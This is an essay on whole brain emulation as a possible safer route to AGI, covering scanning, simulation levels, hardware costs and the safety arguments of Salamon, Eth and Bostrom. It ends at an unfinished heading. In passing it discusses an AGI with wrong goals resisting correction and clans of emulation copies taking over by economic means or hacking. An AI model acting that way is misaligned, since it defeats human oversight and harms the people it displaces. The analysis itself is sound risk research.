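# Whole Brain Emulation as a Route to Safe AGI: Brain Scanning, Nanobots and the Question of Timing

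## What whole brain emulation is

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular person's brain into a computer model that reproduces the brain's internal causal workings closely enough to think and behave as that person would. Science fiction usually calls this "uploading". No one has convincingly done it, even for a fruit fly. The standard technical treatment is Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The paper describes scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail, then building software faithful enough to that structure to behave in essentially the same way as the original brain when run on suitable hardware.

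Some interest in emulation comes from worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A very capable system with the wrong goals might pursue them effectively and resist correction. Alignment is the problem of giving an AGI goals that people would endorse. Some AI safety researchers have hoped that emulated people would be a safer form of AGI because they would start out with human values.

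### Neurons, synapses and the rest

A human brain typically has a volume of 1.2 to 1.4 litres and uses about 20 watts of power. It contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its electrical signals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts 69 billion of them in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the head with a tenth of the brain's volume. Only about 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet that language and planning depend on.

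A neuron combines the inputs that reach it, and when its voltage crosses a threshold it fires a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond. The spike travels down the cell's output fibre, the axon, to synapses, its junctions with other neurons. At most synapses the spike releases a chemical that crosses a tiny gap and binds to receptors, proteins on the receiving cell. The receptors determine whether the chemical pushes that cell towards firing or away from it, and how quickly. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The most precise count, 164 trillion give or take 17 percent, covers only the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex.

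Brain function depends on more than spikes and synapses. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and serotonin, change how large populations of neurons respond. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, insulate and supply the neurons and may also influence their signalling. Plasticity is the brain's capacity to change with experience, chiefly by strengthening, weakening, adding or removing synapses, and most neuroscientists look for the basis of memory in these changes. Wang and Aimone (2024) note in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* that spikes play out over milliseconds while plasticity takes seconds to months, so a model that includes both has to span an awkwardly wide range of timescales.

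### Emulation, simulation and imitation

Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator runs one machine's software on another by reproducing the first machine's low-level operations. Their strict definition treats the brain as a system with an internal state x. A rule f turns the current state and the inputs I into the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g turns the state into outward behaviour, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts in a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F also matches f under a one-to-one mapping between the model's states and the brain's.

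An emulation cannot match the original brain's behavior exactly, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and two copies with slightly different starting points will diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker test, that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that passed would do something the original might have done, though not exactly what the original goes on to do.

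Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, trained on one person's diary. The program learns the statistical patterns of the text and can produce convincing new entries in the author's style. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the copied brain structure, or report that there is none. It would presumably also misremember things, but in the way the author does. The diary contains too little information to reproduce the author's mind, because a great many different brains could have written it. Adding letters and recordings would improve the imitation without making the program's internal rule any more like the author's. This may not matter much in familiar situations, but there is little reason to expect the program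 and the author to respond alike in new ones.

Specialists use the word "simulation" inconsistently. In a 2026 essay, Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, denies that language models are brain simulators, because their architecture differs from the brain's (Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*). In May 2026, in the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, he called them brain simulators "in a sense". Language models are not emulations under either usage.

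Designers of brain-inspired AGI would borrow general features of the brain, such as its learning rules or the layout of the cortex, without copying a particular person's brain. The system might be as capable as a person, but its goals would depend on its design and training, and there would be no human original to compare it with.

### The Fudan simulation

The largest brain model so far falls between these categories. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain. *Simulating the whole brain as an alternative way to achieve AGI*, an article from inside the project, dates the project's launch to December 2018. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) reports 86 billion model neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors (GPUs). The final version appeared in *Nature Computational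 Science* (Lu and colleagues, 2024). One second of brain time took between 65 and 118.8 seconds to compute, depending on how often the neurons fired. The commonly quoted figure of 1/120 of real speed comes from the slower end of that range.

If the simulation emulates anyone, it is the paper's corresponding author, whose brain the team scanned with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). They divided the brain into 23,863 blocks, each 3 millimetres on a side, and set the number of neurons in each block according to its amount of grey matter. They used a second kind of scan, which measures how water diffuses along bundles of fibres, to set the probability that neurons in one block would connect to neurons in another. Within each block, the software drew connections from general statistical patterns. An average block holds about 3.6 million neurons, and the scan contains no information about which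 of them connect to each other.

The team then adjusted the strengths of the synapses until the model's predicted MRI signal followed the real one. The two matched closely at rest, with an average correlation of 0.93. When the author rated pictures for pleasantness, the average correlation across the brain was 0.53. The ratings that the team predicted from the model correlated with the real ones at 0.575.

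These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Lu and colleagues fitted their model using a network of only 200 million neurons, with 100 synapses each, and found that much larger networks generated from the same statistics gave highly consistent MRI signals. A signal that hardly changes when the number of neurons rises four-hundredfold cannot confirm how those neurons are wired. The model also omits learning and synaptic delays. It averages about 560 synapses per neuron, while the team gives a figure as high as 10,000 for the real brain.

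By the definition above, the Fudan model is a generic brain simulation whose large-scale proportions come from one man's brain. It is more impressive as engineering. Wang and Aimone estimate that it included about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the processing speed of an exascale computer, which performs a billion billion operations a second. The largest existing machines may therefore be roughly big enough to model every synapse, at least in this simplified form, but the Fudan team lacked data on where the synapses are.

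### From a brain to a running model

Getting that data is the first of four steps. In the main plan that Sandberg and Bostrom consider, technicians chemically fix a brain, cut it into pieces small enough to image, and photograph every piece finely enough to follow individual fibres from one piece to the next. Laboratories already do this with small samples, but a whole human brain has far more tissue and allows much less damage.

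The next step is to translate the images into a model. Software corrects distortions, traces each cell, finds the synapses and identifies the types of cell. It then has to estimate numbers that the images don't show directly, such as how strongly a synapse affects the neuron receiving its signal. A fruit fly model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 illustrates how rough this translation still is. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it used the mapped wiring of more than 127,400 neurons and over 50 million synapses, but fitted only one free number, a strength shared by every synapse. The team set that number so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons would make a feeding neuron fire at about 80 percent of its maximum. The model then agreed with 91 percent of 164 experimental results on feeding and grooming. That is remarkable for one parameter, and suggests that wiring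 alone reveals a good deal about function. But the tests covered well-studied circuits, the model neurons stayed silent unless stimulated, and neuromodulators did little beyond exciting their targets.

Running the model depends mostly on hardware. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate in the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* that a human-scale model would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) and about ten billion billion operations a second. They expect memory and the links between processors to be tighter limits than processing speed. In a simulation spread over thousands of GPUs, each GPU spends much of its time waiting for spike data from the others.

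Finally, the emulation needs a body and surroundings. Light, sound and touch have to reach the model as spikes, and its outgoing spikes have to move limbs or produce speech. Some chemical signals from the body, such as hormones, may also need substitutes. Sandberg and Bostrom assume a few parts of the body will be enough.

A virtual body can also make a model look more complete than it is. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, feeding and grooming. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of the fly's brain to the body, and posts on social media called the result an upload. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation research, objected in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* and asked for agreed definitions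 and tests of success. Lifelike movement alone would be a poor test, because other researchers have trained ordinary artificial neural networks, with no fly wiring, to make a simulated fly walk and turn rapidly in flight.

### How much detail is enough

Whole brain emulation would simulate a brain without tracking every atom in it. This requires what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that a system can be predicted at some level of description without the finer details below it. Computers have this property, since one can predict a program's output without following the electrons in the chip, but turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies keep affecting large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that emulation is infeasible if the brain lacks scale separation. If the brain has it, one must still choose how much detail to simulate, and they set out eleven levels,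 adapted from a scheme that the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at a workshop in Oxford in 2007.

| Level | What the model tracks |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Mental functions, or whole brain regions and the links between them |
| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spikes of neurons and the changing state of their synapses |
| 5 | Also ion channels, voltages and currents in the parts of each neuron |
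| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and products of metabolism |
| 7–9 | Also proteins, gene activity, and the states and positions of protein complexes |
| 10–11 | Individual molecules, then quantum interactions |

Moving down the table requires more computing power and measurement, while moving up requires more understanding, because the modeller has to know what a region does before replacing it with a summary. This is why emulation would not require a theory of how the brain produces thought. If the parts and the rules for how they interact are accurate, the thinking should follow. However, Sandberg and Bostrom concede that someone must understand the parts well enough to know which data matter.

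In an informal poll, workshop participants generally agreed that levels 4 to 6 would be enough, which they thought would require scanning at 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Two participants were more optimistic about higher-level models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. The poll covered a few invited experts nearly twenty years ago, and no experiment has settled the question since. The Fudan model shows that a single level number can overstate how detailed a model is, since its neurons are at level 4 but its wiring data are closer to level 2.

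The roadmap has separate scales for an emulation's detail and its success. A "functional" emulation produces recognisable brain activity, such as deep sleep. A "species generic" one shows the full range of human behaviour and learning without being anyone in particular. An "individual" emulation keeps most of the memories and skills of one brain and resembles that brain more than any other. In this report, whole brain emulation means at least an individual emulation. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. That would be a problem for the safety argument, which depends on choosing whose values get copied.

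The 2025 report revisits the roadmap after seventeen years of experiments. Sandberg and Bostrom had organised the work around scanning, interpreting the scan and simulating. The largest change is that Zanichelli and colleagues make recording neural activity in living animals a core requirement, alongside mapping and modelling, because wiring leaves too many of a model's parameters undetermined. They also conclude that such recordings will probably never cover a whole human brain neuron by neuron. They propose learning how structure predicts function in worms, fish larvae and flies, where researchers can hope to measure both, and then applying the results to brains for which only the structure is available.

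The report also sets a minimum for using the word "emulation". In the web edition, a model must include approximately all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of its synapses, distinguish types of cell, represent each neuron as at least a simple spiking unit, and run on the timescale of spikes. "Whole brain" there means 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the volume, up from 90 percent of the neurons in the earlier text. The Fudan model does not qualify because it lacks an accurate synapse map. That summary of the minimum leaves out plasticity, which Schons considers necessary for any viable emulation, so a model could meet the published minimum and still be unable to form a new memory.

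## Why a brain emulation might be safer than other AGI

The safety argument for emulation starts with the difficulty of giving an AGI acceptable goals. Anna Salamon explained this difficulty in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and based on joint work with Carl Shulman. A more intelligent agent can rearrange the world more thoroughly to suit its goals, and most rearrangements on that scale would kill people. Values differ greatly between animal species, and the values an AI could have seem to vary far more. Salamon compared designing a safe AI to threading a needle. An emulation would avoid much of the design work because it would start with a particular person's values.

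Other people have contributed parts of the argument, which in full runs as follows:

1. An emulation inherits the values of the person it copies. Salamon called emulations a "relatively known quantity" for this reason.
2. People know how to judge human character. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, expects psychology and psychiatry to help in spotting antisocial tendencies in an emulation, which would make it easier to screen than an unfamiliar kind of AI.
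3. Emulations are easy to copy and could run faster than people. Salamon pointed out that software can move to faster hardware, while a biological mind is stuck with its brain.
4. Emulated people could therefore solve AI alignment, or do enough of the world's work to reduce the demand for riskier AGI. Running alignment researchers faster is the aim of a plan by davidad (the researcher David Dalrymple), the subject of the online discussion *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*. Steven Byrnes, in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, suggests both uses.
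5. Developing emulations before other kinds of AGI therefore lowers the overall risk. Eth argues for this at length, while Salamon said only that it was "probably better".

### Whether human values carry over

Eth compares emulation with AGI built from scratch and brain-inspired AGI by plotting expected safety against similarity to the human brain. One line slopes downwards because more brain-like systems tend to be messier and so harder to align with any values their designers choose. A second line rises towards the far end because a system very close to a human brain already contains human values. Together they make a J-shaped curve, with safety falling from AGI built from scratch to brain-inspired AGI, then rising to its highest point at emulation.

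The curve illustrates the argument, since nobody has data to plot. It implies that an emulation project falling a little short may end up in the dip. Eth places a simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between brain-inspired AGI and emulation, and Schons expects the first emulations to be generic. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), raises the related worry that reproducing someone's values might take a more faithful copy than reproducing their ability to do useful work. If so, a company could have a profitable emulation well before it had a safe one, and then have little commercial reason to continue. Eth worries less about small mistakes, since brains tolerate small disturbances and there is no reason to expect the same of AGI built from scratch.

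The premise also depends on copying the brain's mechanism. Participants in the discussion of davidad's plan considered a shortcut, which was to train a large AI model to predict brain activity the way language models predict text. Lisa Thiergart, a researcher who had also spoken at the workshop where davidad presented his plan, worried that the result would be powerful without being aligned. Like the program trained on a diary, such a model might behave unpredictably in situations its data didn't cover.

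Even a perfect copy would share the flaws of the original person. Humans can be cruel, and some want power over everyone else. Salamon acknowledged this with a picture of marching soldiers, and Bostrom doubts that human nature is a desirable template. Eth replies that people can choose whom to copy. Given the stakes, he expects uploading unusually ethical people to get more support than uploading unusually unethical ones, especially while the technology is new and publicly debated. He concedes that unethical people might have the means to get themselves uploaded anyway.

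I find a different concession of Eth's more damaging.

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy in which companies copy whichever emulations earn the most. Eth accepts that this market selection would probably outweigh any public preference for ethical people. The pool of candidates may also be unusual from the start, because the scanning methods closest to working destroy the brain, so only people willing to die for the project could volunteer.

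### Judging an emulation's character

Anders Sandberg, who took part in the discussion of davidad's plan, argued that people roughly understand human minds, or can at least recognise when one has gone seriously wrong. When human minds fail, they usually fail in familiar ways. This helps if emulations are truly human-like, but may not if they are "humanish", meaning that they look and behave like people but work differently underneath. Sandberg expected experiments to settle which they are, since researchers could check whether an emulation's responses have the same internal causes as a biological brain's.

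Software also allows tests that nobody can run on a living person. Salamon described repeatedly booting an emulation from the same saved state, testing it each time, and then giving it a narrow role in a carefully designed organisation. This could make groups of emulations more predictable than any group of people has been. It would also give whoever owns the hardware extraordinary power over them. Salamon compared the arrangement to a panopticon, a prison in which guards can watch every inmate, and noted that a "Big Brother" could reboot people to keep their goals fixed. She acknowledged that moral objections might rule out the approach.

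The comparison with AI has changed since Eth called it a Herculean task to specify values such as fairness or happiness in a form that an AGI could understand. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, points out that language models trained on human writing already contain a rich model of human values. It adds that researchers can see far more of a language model's internal state than of a person's, and will have put much more effort into aligning and testing it. This weakens the case for preferring an emulation, though a system can model human values accurately without acting on them. Schons took up emulation research mainly to reduce the risks from AI, but says he is now less certain that emulation would produce better-aligned systems, given how quickly AI is developing.

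### How fast an emulation could run

Salamon illustrated the value of speed with the atomic bomb, which the United States built four years before any other country. If a project developed emulations with a similar lead and had enough hardware to run them at 1,000 times human speed, it would have 4,000 years of thinking time in which to design safety measures. Eth reports that Hanson also expects speeds of about 1,000 times, and sometimes a million times or more. Such estimates are based on how much faster electronic circuits switch than neurons fire.

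The LessWrong memo allows for a speedup of up to about five times, which would turn the four years into as many as 20. Its author used the AI model Claude extensively for the writing and calculations and calls the estimates rough, but the steps are explicit enough to check.

The calculation starts from a model in the 2025 report by Zanichelli and colleagues, in which each neuron has five compartments and each of 170 trillion synapses updates 10,000 times a second. This takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98 percent of them for synapses. The memo measures hardware in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. An H100's fastest circuits suit the dense arithmetic of AI models and don't help here. The remaining circuits perform about 67 trillion operations a second, so the model would need roughly 200,000 chips. Fetching every synapse's data from memory at each update would raise the number to between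 400,000 and a million.

Most of that work is unnecessary, because cortical neurons fire only one to five times a second and nothing has happened at the synapse in over 99.9 percent of the updates. Software that updates a synapse only when a spike arrives would run the model an estimated 10 to 50 times faster. Memory then becomes the main limit, because the chips have to hold the state of every synapse, including the idle ones. The memo estimates that this would take 3 to 5 petabytes of memory and 10,000 to 40,000 chips, with a central estimate of 20,000. At $2 per chip per hour, one emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour.

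That central estimate is optimistic. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 3 to 5 petabytes would fill 37,500 to 62,500 of them. The memo's appendix reduces this to 20,000 by storing numbers less precisely and deleting many of the weakest synapses, an approach that, according to the appendix, nobody has validated in a realistic brain simulation. Deleting synapses is an odd way to save memory in a model that is supposed to preserve a particular person. Without the deletions, the appendix estimates about 40,000 chips and $80,000 an hour.

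The model's time step of 0.1 milliseconds limits the emulation's speed, because all the chips have to finish one step and exchange data before the next begins. At human speed they have 100 microseconds per step, and at N times human speed they have 100/N microseconds. With 20,000 chips, each chip handles about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds just to update them.

| Speed relative to a person | Time available per step | What a four-year lead becomes | Feasibility on the memo's figures |
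|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 microseconds | 4 years | Feasible |
| 5× | 20 microseconds | 20 years | About the maximum for 20,000 chips |
| 10× | 10 microseconds | 40 years | Too fast for 20,000 chips to update their neurons |
| 100× | 1 microsecond | 400 years | One network round trip uses up the whole step |
| 1,000× | 0.1 microseconds | 4,000 years | Out of reach for a cluster of this kind |

The limit of 5 times therefore applies to one machine at one price. More chips would shorten the 11 microseconds but not the network delay, which keeps the memo's design below 100 times at any price. At 1,000 times, light would travel only 30 metres during each step. The requirement that every chip synchronise at every step may be too strict, since spikes take time to travel between neurons and the chips might be able to exchange them in batches. Purpose-built hardware might also do better.

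AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but roughly the same memory. Memory determines the number of chips in the memo's machine, and those chips have computing power to spare, so running the emulation at 5 times human speed would cost little more than running it at human speed.

These figures agree with the 2025 report, but this is weak confirmation because the memo takes its starting point from that report. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. The 2008 roadmap's estimates ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. About 15 H100s would be enough for the lowest estimate, while the highest is beyond any foreseeable machine. The Fudan model took more than a minute to compute each second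 of brain time. An emulation running at 5 times human speed would have to be at least 300 times faster than that, with more synapses and more detailed neurons.

An emulation would also need to form new memories to benefit from extra thinking time. The discussion of davidad's plan raises the possibility that if the software failed to reproduce plasticity, an upload would resemble H.M., a patient who could not form new memories. Such an emulation could not carry out a research project, however fast it ran.

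### What copying would add

Copying an emulation takes no new design work, but every running copy needs its own hardware. The memo uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027, and calculates that they could run 5,000 emulations in total, or 50 on one percent of the chips. Salamon had warned that digital minds might go from one copy to billions if hardware accumulated for years before the software was ready. On these figures, such a jump could not happen soon.

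Large numbers of copies would bring their own dangers. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman argues that evolutionary pressures would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups would be well coordinated, and Salamon thought a clan of copies of one person might take over by economic means or by hacking. Each copy might start with ordinary human values, but competition would determine which copies became common. This is a problem for the premise about values, and choosing a good person to scan would only partly solve it.

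Eth thinks an unsafe emulation would be much less dangerous than an unsafe AGI built from scratch. He notes that the world already has billions of beings with human-level intelligence, and none of them has taken it over. He also expects the brain's messy design to slow down self-improvement, which would leave people time to intervene. Salamon made a similar point by comparing the brain to "spaghetti code", but added that people could try variations on it, as evolution did, and copy any that worked.

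The case for emulations as saviours assumes they would be fast and numerous, but Eth's reassurance about bad ones assumes they would be roughly as capable as people. No human dictator has had thousands of loyal copies or centuries of extra time to plan. If the memo is right about speed and cost, early emulations would be fairly easy to contain but also much less useful.

### Using emulations to reduce the risk from AI

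The organiser of the discussion about davidad's plan presents it as a third option besides slowing down AI and making alignment research more productive. Under the plan, alignment researchers would do the same work faster. He compares this with OpenAI's Superalignment proposal, which aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, and suggests that an upload might come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model.

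The memo's main objection is price. The chips for one emulation could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Supporters can answer that they don't trust those models, so the lower price doesn't matter. The comparison with hiring people is harder to dismiss, because people have human values too. The memo assumes that a senior professional costs $200 an hour. An emulation running at 5 times human speed would cost $8,000 for each hour of its own experience, enough to hire 40 people for an hour. Emulation is worth that only if the research has to be done in sequence, so that 40 people working in parallel couldn't finish it as quickly. Some mathematics and theory may be like this, but 5 times is a modest gain for the price. Chips will probably be cheaper by the time anyone has an emulation to run, though that will make rival AI systems cheaper too.

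Byrnes's second use for emulations is to fill the economic role that AGI would otherwise have, which would make it easier to ban AGI built from scratch. A ban would remove the cheapest competitor, but emulations would still have to compete with biological workers, and by the memo's figures they would cost 40 to 200 times as much. Employers would have no reason to use them for ordinary work until their price fell by about that factor.

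He also suggests that modified emulations might become an aligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. But modifying an emulation weakens the advantage of starting with a familiar mind. Bostrom points out that a modified emulation's behavior would be much harder to predict, and Salamon warned that edited brains could quickly become inhuman. Eth expects emulations to be careful, since they would not want to become agents they disapprove of. The memo argues in reply that small biochemical changes already alter people's personalities, and that making someone much smarter is a far larger change, whose effects would probably be harder to interpret than those of changing an artificial system.

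A reviewer of Byrnes's essay proposes that an AI could study an emulation to infer human values. This would require fewer emulations, though one person's values may not represent everyone's. The memo's author thinks interviews, surveys and language models would provide most of this information more cheaply, without killing anyone.

### The second transition

Bostrom accepts that emulations might be fairly safe in themselves, but his best-known objection is that developing them before AGI built from scratch would put humanity through two dangerous transitions instead of one. The brain's architecture limits what an emulation can do. AGI built from scratch has no such limit, so someone will probably build it eventually, and humanity would face a second transition when this more powerful AGI arrived. Salamon agreed that a world of emulations would not be stable, since emulated researchers could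 design AGI faster than biological ones.

A simple formula shows what the disagreement is about. Let *a* be the chance that the arrival of AGI built from scratch ends in catastrophe if only biological humans are there to manage it. Let *e* be the chance of catastrophe when emulations arrive, and *b* the chance of catastrophe from AGI built from scratch if emulations are already there to help. Developing emulations first is safer when

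(1 − e)(1 − b) > 1 − a.

For example, if *a* is 20 percent and *e* is 5 percent, *b* has to be below about 16 percent. Emulations would have to reduce the later risk by enough to offset the risk they add. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has good estimates of any of the three. The formula also leaves out the chance that emulation research would produce brain-inspired AGI first, which both Bostrom and Eth consider the most dangerous kind.

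Eth agrees that the second transition is the larger danger, and argues that emulations would make it much safer. Emulated researchers could include unusually intelligent and ethical people, think faster than biological researchers, and supply more of the feedback that an AI needs to learn human values. If they could not build a safe AGI, he reasons, biological humans would be even less likely to succeed. He also cites Hanson's prediction that most emulations would be smarter, more patient and less prone to mistakes than most people today, and perhaps more law-abiding and better prepared for disasters. But Hanson also predicts a more competitive world, and Eth admits that competition could lead companies to neglect safety in a race to build AGI.

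Bostrom recognises several of these benefits. A new AI would have less of an advantage over emulations that were already fast and numerous, and people may find it easier to control a system whose abilities are closer to their own. Emulations could also extend the lead of the group that developed them first, which might then work on AGI without much pressure from rivals. Salamon adds that emulations would speed up along with their computers, so computers would no longer seem to them to be getting faster, and the emulations would have more subjective time to monitor dangerous AI experiments.

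According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition, but is unsure whether it still helps once the risk from the second is included. The case for promoting emulation is stronger for someone who doubts that biological humans can solve the control problem and worries less about brain-inspired AGI or about power being divided among many competing groups.

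Nearly all the benefits Eth argues for depend on emulations being fast and numerous. Hanson's predictions are about a period when emulations are cheaper to hire than people and the economy has had time to adjust to them. If an hour of an emulation's time cost $8,000 or more, that period would not have begun. A small team of emulations running at 5 times human speed might still improve the odds in the second transition, but by much less than a civilisation with 4,000 years to prepare would.

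## What a brain scan would have to record

To copy someone's values and memories, a scan has to capture whatever in the brain stores them. The simplest possibility is that the wiring does, in which case a connectome, a synapse-level map of which neurons connect to which, would be enough to build an emulation. That would help, because structure is much easier to measure than activity. Technicians can preserve a dead brain and spend years imaging it, but to measure activity they have to record neurons as they fire, without harming the living tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever record every neuron in a human brain, but they see no fundamental obstacle to mapping every synapse in a mammal's. However, they call inferring function from structure an unsolved problem, so nobody yet knows how much a map of a dead brain would reveal about how it worked.

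### The argument from speed

In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad lays out a standard argument for ignoring most of the brain's chemistry:

1. People think and react quickly, so individual neurons must respond more quickly still.
2. Chemicals can't diffuse far in that time. They can cross the gap at a synapse, but not much more.
3. Any fast signalling outside the synapses must therefore be electrical.
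4. Electrical signals depend on differences in voltage, and in brain tissue these exist only across membranes, the thin walls that enclose cells.
5. The information processing behind thought therefore depends entirely on membranes and synapses.

If this is right, an emulation can leave out gene regulation, chemical marks on DNA and the microtubules that stiffen cells from within.

Rough numbers make the second step plausible. A molecule diffusing along a line takes about t = x²/2D to cover a distance x, where D measures how quickly it diffuses. For a small molecule in water, D is around half a square micrometre per millisecond. Such a molecule takes less than a microsecond to cross a synaptic gap of 20 nanometres, a tenth of a second to cover 10 micrometres, about the width of a cell body, and over a quarter of an hour to cover a millimetre.

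The argument is about what can carry a quick thought from one neuron to the next, but slower processes can still determine how the neurons respond. A hormone that takes an hour to act is too slow to carry signals during a snap decision, but it may affect every such decision someone makes that afternoon. Lisa Thiergart raised a similar objection about glia, which affect how fast neurons conduct signals and may influence plasticity.

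davidad himself thinks people take the conclusion too far. They assume that the shapes and connections of the membranes are all that matters, as if every membrane were made of the same stuff. Much of the work is done by proteins embedded in the membrane, which turn incoming neurotransmitters into electrical signals, shape the spikes and release neurotransmitters at the far end. He expects at least dozens of kinds to differ enough to matter. A scan would then have to measure the density of each kind all over each neuron. He is about 70 percent confident that membrane proteins will be a "blocker" for his plan.

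Scanning would be easier if, as the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung has suggested, the brain contains only a few hundred types of neuron, each behaving in roughly the same way at all its synapses, and researchers can recognise the types by shape. davidad doubts this because he thinks synapses store much of what people remember in the relative densities of their receptors, so two neurons of the same type could hold different memories. He allows that the size of a synapse might be a good enough guide to its strength, in which case fast X-ray imaging might be adequate even though it can't distinguish many proteins.

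He is less worried about glia and puts the chance that they will be a blocker at about 30 percent. Any computation they do probably depends on their own membrane proteins, and they are in the tissue that has to be scanned anyway. Another participant in the discussion thought glia might do a lot of computation, but slowly, so simulating them would take more memory than processing power. All these figures are personal guesses.

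davidad proposes replacing the guesses with evidence from experiments on organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory. Researchers could film an organoid's neurons firing, then slice and scan the same tissue, and see whether a model built from the scan reproduced the activity. The discussion's organiser pointed out that an organoid has no behaviour to check. Someone could instead teach a worm where to forage, upload it and test whether the upload remembered. Another concern was that a model with so many adjustable numbers might fit the data well and still be wrong.

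### Processing inside cells

Eth reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from davidad. Neuroscientists used to picture neurons as simple nodes that pass spikes across passive synapses, but have repeatedly had to revise that picture. Cell bodies, axons and dendrites (the branches that receive most of a neuron's inputs) also perform computation. About ten common neurotransmitters and 200 less common neuromodulators affect how neurons interact. Neurons can also influence each other without a synapse, through local electric fields or chemicals that diffuse in the fluid between cells. Most of these discoveries surprised neuroscientists, and Eth expects more surprises.

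Eth concludes that researchers will have to observe these processes at nanometre scale in a living brain. Sandberg and Bostrom had hoped to learn the missing details from laboratory experiments, such as those on neurons in a dish, and to use the resulting models to guide further experiments. Eth strongly doubts that this would yield enough detail, because biological systems can behave quite differently outside the body.

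Researchers certainly need measurements of living brains to learn how each kind of neuron works, and Eth's evidence mostly concerns this purpose. It is less clear that they need them to learn what is peculiar to the person they are copying. A dendrite's computation depends on its shape and the proteins in its membrane, and a sufficiently detailed scan of a dead brain would record both. Researchers could learn what those shapes and proteins do from animals, as Zanichelli and colleagues propose, or from samples that surgeons remove from patients. They would have to scan each person's living brain only if some individual detail affected behaviour but left no trace in preserved tissue. Eth doesn't identify such a detail, though his point about surprises applies here too.

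### Moods and motives

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues that a connectome would leave out a good deal of someone's personality, intelligence and experience. Drugs can quickly make a person calm or excited, or cause hallucinations, probably without changing any connections. Testosterone, which doesn't appear in a wiring diagram, predicts aggression. Two brains with identical wiring could therefore be in very different psychological states, as in Mandelbaum's example of a lively person whose upload is a "sickly sloth".

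The evidence from drugs shows that recording the wiring alone would not be enough. A person who takes a sedative generally keeps their memories and recovers their usual temperament when it wears off. This suggests that the wiring may hold most of what someone knows, while neuromodulators set how they feel and react. If so, an emulation with the right wiring but the wrong chemistry could have the original person's memories without their patience or kindness. That would be a serious error in a project meant to copy good character, and a memory test would not detect it.

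Mandelbaum thinks supporters of emulation have to accept one of two views. One is "subneural functionalism", which holds that the mind depends on what the brain's parts do, but that the relevant parts are smaller than neurons. A scan would then have to record far more data, and if it had to copy the brain molecule by molecule, emulation would be unfeasible. However, many levels of detail lie between a wiring diagram and a copy of every molecule, including davidad's protein densities and the levels that most participants in the 2007 Oxford workshop thought would be enough.

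The other view is the biological theory of consciousness, which the philosopher Ned Block defends. It holds that experience depends on the brain's particular electrical and chemical machinery, so software could not have experiences. Software could in principle be conscious under two rival theories. One holds that a mental state is conscious when the mind has a thought about it, and the other that a state is conscious when it is available to many mental processes at once. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled out the biological theory, not that it is true.

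He does infer from it that an upload without feelings might have no motives, and perhaps no beliefs, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. Uploads would then be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to direct. That would defeat the safety argument's first premise, because there would be no values to inherit.

This worry is weaker for an emulation as Sandberg and Bostrom define it, because the model has to reproduce the internal causes of behaviour. If a pattern of neural activity sends a hungry person to the kitchen, an accurate copy will send the virtual body to a virtual kitchen, whether or not the emulation feels hungry. Philosophers could still disagree over whether to call this a desire. The answer would matter greatly for how people ought to treat emulations, but much less for predicting what they would do.

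### Forty years with the worm's wiring map

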